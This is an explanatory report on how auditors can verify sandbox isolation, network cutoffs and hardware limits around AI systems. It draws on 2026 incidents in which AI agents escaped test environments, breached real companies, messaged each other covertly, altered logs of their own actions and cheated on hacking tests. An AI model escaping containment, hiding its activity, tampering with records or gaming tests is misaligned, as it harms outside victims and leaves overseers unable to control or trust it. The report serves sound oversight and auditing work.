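# Verifying isolation, network cutoffs and hardware limits around AI systems

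## What a configuration report leaves open

Companies often limit the harm an AI system can cause by restricting what it can reach or do. A company may run a model on a machine with no route to the internet, close a particular network path, or cap the speed at which its chips exchange data. These restrictions are deployment safety properties, which are features of how someone runs an AI system that are meant to limit harm. One advantage they have over training a model to behave well is that a restriction such as a missing network cable still works if the model behaves badly.

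Outsiders usually see a configuration report rather than the property itself. A configuration report is a statement by the company, or by its software, of how it has set the system up. Examples include a dashboard that reads "network access: disabled", a sentence in a published safety document and an engineer's assurance in a meeting. The operator is the party that runs the system and makes the claim, and the auditor is the party that checks it. The auditor might work for a private firm, a regulator or a foreign government. Research papers often call these roles "prover" and "verifier". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms and adds that the prover may be trying to prove something false.

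A configuration report may not match the physical facts about cables, chips and signals that it describes, even when everyone involved is honest. In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) used "verifiability" to mean an operator's ability to make claims about a data centre that third parties can check. Aarne described the existing tools for this as a patchwork, much of it without standards.

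### Isolation, network cutoffs and hardware limits

Isolation means that nothing inside an environment can reach anything outside it. A company that wants to know whether a new model can break into computers might put the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, and fill the sandbox with dummy machines for the model to attack. If the isolation holds, only the dummies are at risk. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, where the environment has no network connection to the outside.

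A network cutoff is narrower because it closes one path and leaves others open. An operator might let its staff send questions to a model over the office network but block every outgoing internet connection from the servers that store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The block is meant to stop egress, which is data leaving a machine, cluster or building. A claim about a cutoff covers only a particular route, so it can be true while data leaves by another route.

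A hardware limit restricts what machines can do, regardless of where their data goes. The usual example in AI is an interconnect limit, a cap on how fast AI chips or servers can exchange data. Training a leading model requires many chips that constantly exchange data at high speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore discusses grouping chips into pods, with fast communication inside each pod and only slow communication with anything outside it. Combining many such pods into one large training machine would be hard.

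Each of these properties puts a different burden on an auditor. Isolation means that there are no open paths, so finding one disproves it, but an auditor can't quite prove it by finding closed paths, however many there are. An auditor can measure a bandwidth cap and state it with a margin of error, but somebody still has to show that the measured link is the only one. A cutoff is the easiest of the three to state exactly, but also the easiest to mistake for isolation.

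### Two ways a report misleads

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely cited guide to checking security controls, SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*. When NIST announced the draft of the guide's fifth revision (2021), it wrote that assessors should determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can be implemented correctly and still fail to produce the desired outcome, and that difference matters a great deal for configuration reports.

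Sometimes the actual setting differs from the reported one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the company told its model that a test environment had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left access on, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm it was working with knew. Anyone who had compared the report with the machine's actual settings would have found the mismatch.

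In other cases the setting is reported correctly, but the property it is meant to guarantee still fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, published in March 2026, describes a cloud sandbox for AI-written code that reported network access as disabled while researchers got data out through a service that the setting left running. Amazon, which sells the sandbox, concluded that it was working as designed and changed the documentation to describe limited external access. An auditor could not have found this fault by checking the setting, because the fault lay in assuming that nothing could get out when network access was set to disabled.

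Better access to the operator's settings helps an auditor catch a report that misstates them. If the report is accurate but the setting is inadequate, that access doesn't help, and the auditor has to test or measure the isolation, cutoff or limit itself.

### Four kinds of evidence

The operator's word is the weakest evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, questioning a company's staff can never by itself support a conclusion that a control works. Someone who answers sincerely may still not know the truth, and in the Anthropic case nobody did. Interviews are still worth holding. NIST defines them partly by their ability to "lead to the location of evidence", and a technician who remembers a temporary cable from last spring, for example, can save an auditor a week.

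The next kind of evidence is settings and logs produced by the operator's software. They are more detailed than anyone's memory, and the software usually wrote them before any dispute arose. But the operator controls the software, and a log of network connections includes only those the logging program detected. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors who rely on company-produced information should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over both. For an isolation claim, completeness is much harder to test, because the worry is a connection that nobody recorded.

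An auditor can test a sandbox directly, without relying on a description of its configuration, by running a program inside it that tries to reach the outside. Such a test can catch both wrong settings and inadequate ones, which neither interviews nor logs can reliably do. It doesn't cover routes the auditor did not try, machines the auditor did not test, or other times. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because operators change their systems constantly. An operator who can tell a test from ordinary use may also arrange for the test to go well. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest company might recognise outsiders' probes of its public AI products and fake the answers, though they think recognising the probes may be difficult.

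The strongest evidence is a physical observation or measurement that the operator cannot alter. The auditor might follow every cable out of a room, fit a network tap that copies passing traffic for inspection, or use a power meter under the auditor's own control. The PCAOB's general principle is that evidence an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. The PCAOB also notes in its standard that an observation covers only the moment when it is made, and that people may work differently while being watched. A permanent instrument reduces the first problem, but it misses whatever lies beyond its reach, such as a second building. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on the operator being unable to alter it, which somebody also has to check.

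SP 800-53A, an official security guide, recognises three methods of assessment: examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) takes its procedures from that guide and defines the methods. Examining means reviewing, studying, inspecting or analysing something. Interviewing means holding discussions about it. Testing means exercising it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with what was expected. One worked example, on limits for administrator accounts, lists configuration settings and audit records among the things to examine, and the mechanisms that enforce the limits among the things to test. An assessor who has only read the settings has therefore examined the control but not yet tested it.

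The NIST scheme sorts evidence by what the assessor does, not by who controls the thing assessed, so a reading from the operator's meter and a reading from the auditor's own meter could both count as examination. That is probably fine for a cooperative organisation, but it leaves out the distinction that matters most in the harder cases below. The scheme's treatment of missing evidence is worth copying everywhere. Ross and Pillitteri allow the finding "other than satisfied" when the assessor could not get enough information, so missing evidence does not count as a pass.

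### Hashes, commitments, signatures and roots of trust

Four ideas from computer security come up whenever an auditor tries to strengthen evidence that has passed through the operator's hands.

A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone can compute it from the data, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. With a well-designed hash, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same fingerprint. An auditor who records the hash of a settings file in March can therefore check in June whether the file has changed, without having kept a copy. A matching hash does not show that the file was accurate in March.

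In a commitment, the operator gives the auditor the hash of a record now and shows the record itself later, if the auditor asks. If an operator commits to its network log every night, and a month later the auditor asks for the log of the ninth, the operator cannot substitute a rewritten log, because it would not match the hash. But the operator could have written a false log on the ninth and committed to that.

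A digital signature shows where data came from. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this could work for a chip that measures its own activity. The chip generates both keys and shares the public one before measurement begins. It then signs each measurement with the private key, so the auditor can confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody changed it on the way. If someone has tampered with the meter inside the chip, the chip will still put a valid signature on the false reading.

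All three techniques shift the auditor's trust to other components, and ultimately to the root of trust, the component that everyone assumes is trustworthy and on which the other checks depend. A border officer accepts a passport because a government office issued it, without inspecting the office. Similarly, an auditor may trust a log because a program signed it, the program because a chip attested to it, and the chip because of a key the manufacturer put there. This chain has to end somewhere, and if it ends at something the operator can change, the signed log is no more trustworthy than a configuration report.

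### Four cases an auditor may face

Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor should obtain more evidence when the risk is higher, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. The second point matters more here because additional logs from a dishonest operator add little assurance.

A careless operator wants the property to hold and does not know that it has failed. The operator has not falsified its records, though they may be incomplete, so settings, logs and a decent behavioural test will usually be enough to find the failure. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar judgement about the layout of AI clusters. They think ordinary management software may be the easiest source of information when the actor is friendly, but doubt that it could be made secure against someone who wants to tamper with it.

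A dishonest operator knows that the property fails and wants the auditor to believe otherwise. Its statements and logs lose most of their value as evidence, and it can prepare for any inspection it expects. Even an in-person visit may be inconclusive. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an indictment alleging that the defendants used false records, and thousands of non-working replica servers staged for inspection, to hide the shipment of real AI servers to China. No court has yet decided these allegations, and they concern where hardware was, not how anyone had configured it. But if they are true, inspectors who counted machines were observing objects that the defendants had staged for them, and testing whether the machines ran would have been a more demanding check.

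When an AI system acts against its own containment, an honest operator may hand over false records because the system has altered them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that some of its agents escaped restricted test environments, tampered with company systems and tried to conceal what they had done. OpenAI now says that highly capable agents can work around technical controls. Even if the staff are sincere, the evidence therefore has to come from somewhere the AI system cannot write to. Physical evidence is unusually good in this case, because a program cannot pull out a cable or fill a warehouse with dummy hardware without a person or robot to do it, and the operator has every reason to help the auditor look.

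A hostile state can do what a dishonest company does, with far more money and with control over its own territory. It may be able to corrupt the supply of chips and sensors, or put pressure on staff who might talk. It may also own a data centre that the auditor has never heard of. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks, checking that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. Even flawless evidence about one declared building doesn't help with the second task. For redundancy, they propose six largely independent layers. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices (network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power), and three on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Interviews are weak alone, but even against a hostile state they are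 included as one layer among several. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the layers built on chips and devices until research has advanced a good deal.

The evidence needed does increase, then, as the concern moves from a careless operator to a hostile state. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a similar scale, from largely taking the company's word to "treaty-grade" checks. The increase is partly because deliberate violations and accidents tend to happen at different weak points. Baker and colleagues reason that a party trying to avoid detection will break whichever rule the auditor is least likely to catch it breaking, so the whole scheme is only as good as its weakest check. Suppose a building has three possible routes out, and the auditor's checks would catch a violation on them 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the time. If an accidental fault is equally likely on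 each route, the checks will catch it about 63 per cent of the time, the average of the three. An adversary who knows the checks will take the third route, where the chance of detection is only 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues note that this rule of thumb ignores an adversary who cheats a little on every route at once.

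## Testing whether a sandbox is cut off from the internet

A program that tries to reach the internet from inside a sandbox can disprove a claim of isolation, but its failure to get through proves less than it may seem. Two incidents that became public in July 2026 illustrate the difference. In one, an ordinary connection attempt would have exposed the fault within seconds. In the other, the same attempt would have failed, and an auditor relying on it would have approved a sandbox that AI agents later got out of. (An agent is an AI model set up to take many actions in a row on its own, such as running commands.)

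### An open connection and an indirect one

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can hack, partly with tests built by outside firms such as Irregular, which simulates company networks. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a dummy machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the misconfiguration mentioned earlier had left the machines online. Models that got stuck looked for other targets and found real ones. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the systems of the company behind that website. In another run, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was available.

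Anthropic had written the sentence about internet access for machines that Irregular had built. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and concedes that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal it. Irregular promises in *Addressing Recent Incidents* to set up a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

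Irregular traces the fault to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic writes that each of the three incidents it first reported involved a different scenario. An auditor would want to resolve this discrepancy, because it determines whether a clean result in one environment is evidence about the others. OpenAI's models also carried out breaches from Irregular's test environments, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

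OpenAI's larger incident began in a sandbox where the company had blocked direct internet access but let programs use an internal service for installing software. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access "proved insufficient" when programs could reach shared services that might offer a way out.

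OpenAI had checked this sandbox. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says that it had "tested and validated" it. Whatever those tests covered, they missed the flaws that the agents went on to find. The main dates, all from OpenAI's two accounts, are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to get out through the internal service and fails |
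| 26 May | Agents have internet access by this date, and an internal team sees instances of it at about the same time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test that is misusing the service, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have administrator-level control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | With fixes in place, hacking tests resume |
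| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the break-in at Hugging Face |

Detection took 11 days counting from 8 July, or almost eight weeks counting from 26 May, even though some OpenAI staff had seen disallowed internet access near the start of that longer period. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI first responded on 17 July by asking Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had touched its data.

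An auditor can't treat an absence of complaints as evidence that a sandbox was cut off from the internet, because victims may not notice an incident. Anthropic's first set of incidents involved three organisations. By the time it published, the company had made contact with two of them, and neither had detected anything.

### What a failed connection attempt proves

A failed connection attempt is evidence only about the routes tried, from one machine, at one moment. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, the company's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. An auditor watching that attempt would have recorded a pass. The agent then got out through the internal service. Repeating the direct attempt many times would probably have produced only passes, because the controls worked on the route they covered.

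The result also depends on who is trying to get through. The agent that tried the internal service on 8 May failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using information that agents had left for one another. A standard test script covers only what its author thought of, so it can keep reporting that the sandbox is closed long after a more capable or more patient intruder has found a way through.

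Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, restarted its tests on 7 July and lost containment on 8 July. OpenAI warns in its report that gaps often appear through human error, or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. An environment can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. Irregular points out that people constantly register new web addresses, so a company name that was fictional when an engineer chose it may later belong to somebody.

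If the outside server is down or the test program has the wrong address, the connection will fail even if the sandbox isn't cut off. The auditor can check for these faults by running the same program from a machine with a working internet connection and confirming that it reaches the server.

Attempting a direct connection is a much stronger test for an open path than watching how models behave in trial runs, because it would find the path the first time. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 trial simulations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing a model attack something real, assuming the runs were independent.

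### The checks the companies adopted

By the end of August both AI companies had published new procedures. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally.

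Under these practices, a sandbox has no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify that configuration before every evaluation. The sandbox still needs one outside connection, to the model's API (the interface other programs use to communicate with the model), because the model runs elsewhere and its commands take effect in the sandbox. "No network access" is therefore not literally true even of a sandbox that follows the guidance. An auditor can instead test the claim that the sandbox has no outside connection except the one to the API. A careful auditor would then report the machines tested, the date and the connection attempts that failed, without declaring the sandbox isolated.

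Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold a rehearsal, closely supervised by people, offline and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model to be tested first analyses the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A test script can miss escape routes that its writer didn't think of. The rehearsal partly solves this problem because the model looking for a way out is the same one the sandbox will have to contain.

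The rehearsal is informative only if its conditions resemble the real ones. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. A short rehearsal on solvable tasks would therefore be an easier test of the sandbox. Anthropic recommends long rehearsals. It also asks evaluators to confirm that every task in the real evaluation is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

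During the run, evaluators should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the exercise if the model goes outside its permitted scope. Irregular's experience shows that this is hard in a hacking test, because the logs are full of attacks that are mostly legitimate parts of the exercise, and existing monitoring tools flag those too. Network destinations should be easier to judge. If a sandbox is supposed to have no internet access, any traffic from it to a public address is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do.

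OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate should be given less weight because OpenAI improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. People also have to act on alerts. The warning signs in May and June reached people at OpenAI, but the tests continued. The company now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

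Under another of Anthropic's changes, evaluators should now write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence described the sandbox's configuration incorrectly, which gave models that found themselves online a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. The new sentence is an instruction, so it still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access.

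OpenAI puts more emphasis on repeated testing. Its report argues that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, and that companies should keep trying to break it with their own AI agents. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. In all these measures, operators check themselves or their contractors, which should catch many careless mistakes. If an operator might be dishonest, an auditor would need to run the probes, or at least choose when and where they run.

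### Retesting in the payment-card industry

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) already requires companies that handle card payments to retest their network boundaries on a schedule. Many of these companies use segmentation, which separates the systems that hold card data (the cardholder data environment, or CDE) from the rest of their network. WithPCI's *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks* reproduces the full clause, which requires penetration tests at least every 12 months and after any change to the barrier. In these tests, testers try to get past the barrier as an intruder would. The tests must cover every method of segmentation in use, and the tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent. Service providers must test at least every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards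 Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025).

The clause exists because many attackers have reached card data from networks that the owner thought were isolated, and a test can reveal a failed or misconfigured barrier. The fault at Irregular fits that description well, although a sandbox is meant to contain an agent, while the card industry is trying to keep intruders out.

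The intervals suit AI sandboxes less well. The earliest incident that Anthropic has found in Irregular's environments dates from January 2026, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. An annual test could easily have missed it in that time, and a six-monthly test might only just have caught it. At OpenAI, agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. The card rule's duty to retest after any change is more useful. OpenAI's system created a fresh environment for each run, and for operators who work that way, the duty is close to Anthropic's rule of checking before every evaluation.

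The rule has another limitation for an outside auditor. To assess compliance, the assessor examines the testing method and the latest test results, and interviews staff about who carried out the test. In NIST's terms, the assessor has to examine and interview but doesn't have to test. That may be reasonable for a company that wants to know whether its barrier works, but a dishonest operator could supply false results.

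### Searching past runs for escapes

An auditor who arrives after the event has to work from records, because they can't test the sandbox as it was. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts, which record a model's reasoning and actions during a run. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought the model could have had internet access. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

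The search had missed some runs. In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it found more from runs that had had internet access. It disclosed in a later assessment that these included a fourth incident, the one from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. A search limited to runs that might have been online also depends on the operator knowing which runs those were, and the operator had already been wrong about that.

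Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, a little under 2 per cent, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

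The later search provides much better evidence than the first. It did not depend on a list of runs that might have been online, and it found the cases that were already known. But those cases may have shaped the search, so finding them again is only a modest test of its sensitivity. The result also does not rule out less serious incidents or activity that the transcripts did not record.

A model used as the reviewer may also accept false claims made by the model it is reviewing. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents and found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the booby-trapped software package because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it stated what its models believed based on what they had written. It later acknowledged that it should have avoided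 such strong claims. An auditor can treat the commands and network addresses in a transcript as a log, but should give the model's reasoning only about as much weight as an interview.

### Logs that an agent can alter

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident and estimated that in more than 7 per cent of them agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI under negotiated terms of access.

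The investigators looked for subtle alterations but found only small ones that were easy to spot. They think that if agents had managed any ambitious tampering, some cases of intermediate severity would have turned up too. But they accept that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. They also could not rule out that agents had edited records afterward. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored their messages to one another by 19 July, and OpenAI did not make the copy that the investigators used until 20 July. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly for ordinary technical reasons such as restarts.

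OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its automated graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of their work.

Even if OpenAI is right, the episode changes how much an auditor can infer from a log that shows no escape. An entry that records an escape is still good evidence, since neither the agent nor the operator has much reason to invent one. But if the agent could write to the log, the lack of such an entry is much weaker evidence that no escape happened. The auditor needs to know who could alter the log and when a copy was first stored where they couldn't change it. A nightly commitment to the log would expose only edits made after the commitment.

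Records held by somebody else are more useful. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the two companies found the same stolen credentials in their separate investigations, and Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's internal service. To hide that connection, the agents would have had to alter both companies' records consistently. An auditor can get similar corroboration from a network tap under their own control, without waiting for another organisation to be attacked.

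### Whether a sealed sandbox is enough

The sandboxes in these incidents were arguably not good enough. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Irregular thinks that better implementation of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though it doubts this will remain true as models improve. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI's security work, noting that the company did nothing when a team saw suspicious activity in May, and that in July it rebuilt the affected service without fixing a publicly known flaw in the underlying system. OpenAI later removed the service from that research environment. If it had done so in May, the agents would not have had the route they used in July.

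The argument against relying on sandboxes is that capable agents can find flaws nobody has thought to test for. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Later events give this view some support. Green notes that in September, after announcing its new protections, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot by a different path.

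Some tests also can't take place in a sealed sandbox. Irregular argues that realistic hacking tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a test of the sandbox's boundary would have found nothing wrong.

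Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also want other protections, including models that stop when they find themselves somewhere they shouldn't be. Models don't yet do this reliably. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in simulation, the model that had published the malicious package was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the hacking test. The companies made these measurements themselves, and an outsider would find them much harder to check than whether a connection is closed.

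A sealed sandbox is probably not enough on its own for the most capable agents, but an auditor can test it more directly than any other protection. The test is less informative when the sandbox has to allow more connections. If the only permitted connection is to the model, the auditor can examine it closely and check that others are blocked. Each additional service adds software that may have unknown flaws, and a failed attempt to reach the internet directly doesn't show whether those flaws exist.

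## Agreeing the claim and the auditor's access

An auditor can only check a claim that could turn out to be false, and "the system is isolated" is too vague for that. If data leaves through a maintenance cable, the operator can say that "the system" never included the cable. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The complaint is about the danger of people losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Isolation is easier to check, because an auditor can list the connections and test each one.

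### Writing a claim that can be checked

Suppose a company runs hacking tests on 40 servers in one room and tells an auditor that "the test system is isolated". The auditor first has to ask what the system is isolated from, which could be the internet, the rest of the company's network, or other tests running at the same time. OpenAI intended its agents to have no contact with one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service. A failed attempt to reach the internet would not have revealed those exchanges. The company in our example means only the internet.

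The auditor and the company next settle which machines the claim covers. The 40 servers probably depend on others, such as a storage system and a computer that assigns jobs, and an intruder could pass data through any of them. So the auditor asks for the serial number of everything that exchanges data with the servers, and the list comes to 46 machines. If a later visit to the room turns up a 47th, the company has to explain the discrepancy.

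The company should claim that the connections it lists are the only ones, which is stronger than claiming that it has blocked certain connections. The claim also has to cover indirect routes, because a system linked to an internal server may be able to reach the internet through it if that server is online. This is roughly how OpenAI's agents got out.

The company then describes two exceptions. The servers send requests to the model's API, and an engineer connects a laptop every Tuesday to install updates. For each exception, the two sides write down the destination, the purpose and the traffic allowed. The auditor should expect to spend a good deal of time on these exceptions, since they are open routes that the company intends to keep.

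The claim also needs dates. "Isolated from 1 to 31 March" requires records for the whole month, while "isolated when the auditor visited" requires a single test. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions they depend on, and to lapse when something material changes. Here, a new machine, cable or firewall rule would suspend the finding until the auditor checked again.

Finally, the two sides have to decide what counts as a breach before either knows the result. The company might prefer to count only data that actually left. But on that definition, the misconfigured machines in Anthropic's tests would have passed until the first model noticed that it was online. An open route is a better definition. The agreed claim might then read:

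> From 1 to 31 March, the 46 listed machines had no route to the public internet, direct or through another machine, except the listed connection to the model's API and the listed Tuesday maintenance session. Any other open route is a breach, even if no data passed through it. Any period without monitoring records is unverified.

This wording is less reassuring than the original sentence, and the company may realize while drafting it that it can't sign. Anthropic and Irregular might have discovered their misunderstanding this way, because one of them would have had to sign a statement that there was no internet connection.

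### Four levels of assurance

How confidently an auditor can endorse such a claim depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of a whole company's safety and security. A check on one room would be a small part of such an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
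| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its API, some internal documents, written statements from the company | The system examined has no glaring problems | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; samples of logs, incident history, records of computing use, interviews across departments | The company followed its policies in the areas sampled | Problems in other areas; sophisticated fraud |
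| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | The claim is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware supply; collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The claim holds even against a well-funded party determined to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

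At level 1, the auditor of the 40 servers would read the network diagram and largely trust the company's word that it was complete. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own connection tests and ask technicians about them separately, which should expose most carelessness. An auditor dealing with a dishonest company would need at least level 3. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on level 3 when the stakes were very high.

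They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and that level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Auditors may be able to check a narrow claim about isolation sooner. An unannounced visit to one room belongs to level 4 but needs no new technology, whereas ruling out a hidden training run anywhere in a company probably does.

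The terms of access also need to be in writing. Brundage and colleagues say they should specify what auditors may examine, how they may store it, when the company may restrict or revoke access, and who resolves disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference. So if the company in the example won't open a locked cable cupboard and gives no good reason, the auditor should count that against the company's claim, as well as reporting that every route tested was closed. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that the company can't observe or influence. For a test of isolation, that would include keeping the date secret from the company.

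### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two investigations of the 2026 incidents show how much such terms can vary. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before for inquiries of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed. The agreement left out other questions on METR's list, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned repairs. The findings therefore cover what the agents did once they were out of the sandbox, but they can't support a claim that agents can no longer escape it.

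OpenAI also set the dates for the analysis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company asked for 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give the formal window as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all their data came from 7 July or later. Both windows exclude the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's own report on the incident omitted the prompt it had given the agents.

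The six days were originally planned as two. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 more, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, the report would have been thinner and based on records the company had selected, and readers might not have been able to tell.

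Wijk and colleagues say they could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. They had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and the investigators can't rule out that the model misled them. Even so, they call the exercise an excellent precedent and praise the openness of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed.

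Anthropic's terms are broader. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), the company announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents over an initial eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but the company could still refuse an extension, which requires both sides to agree.

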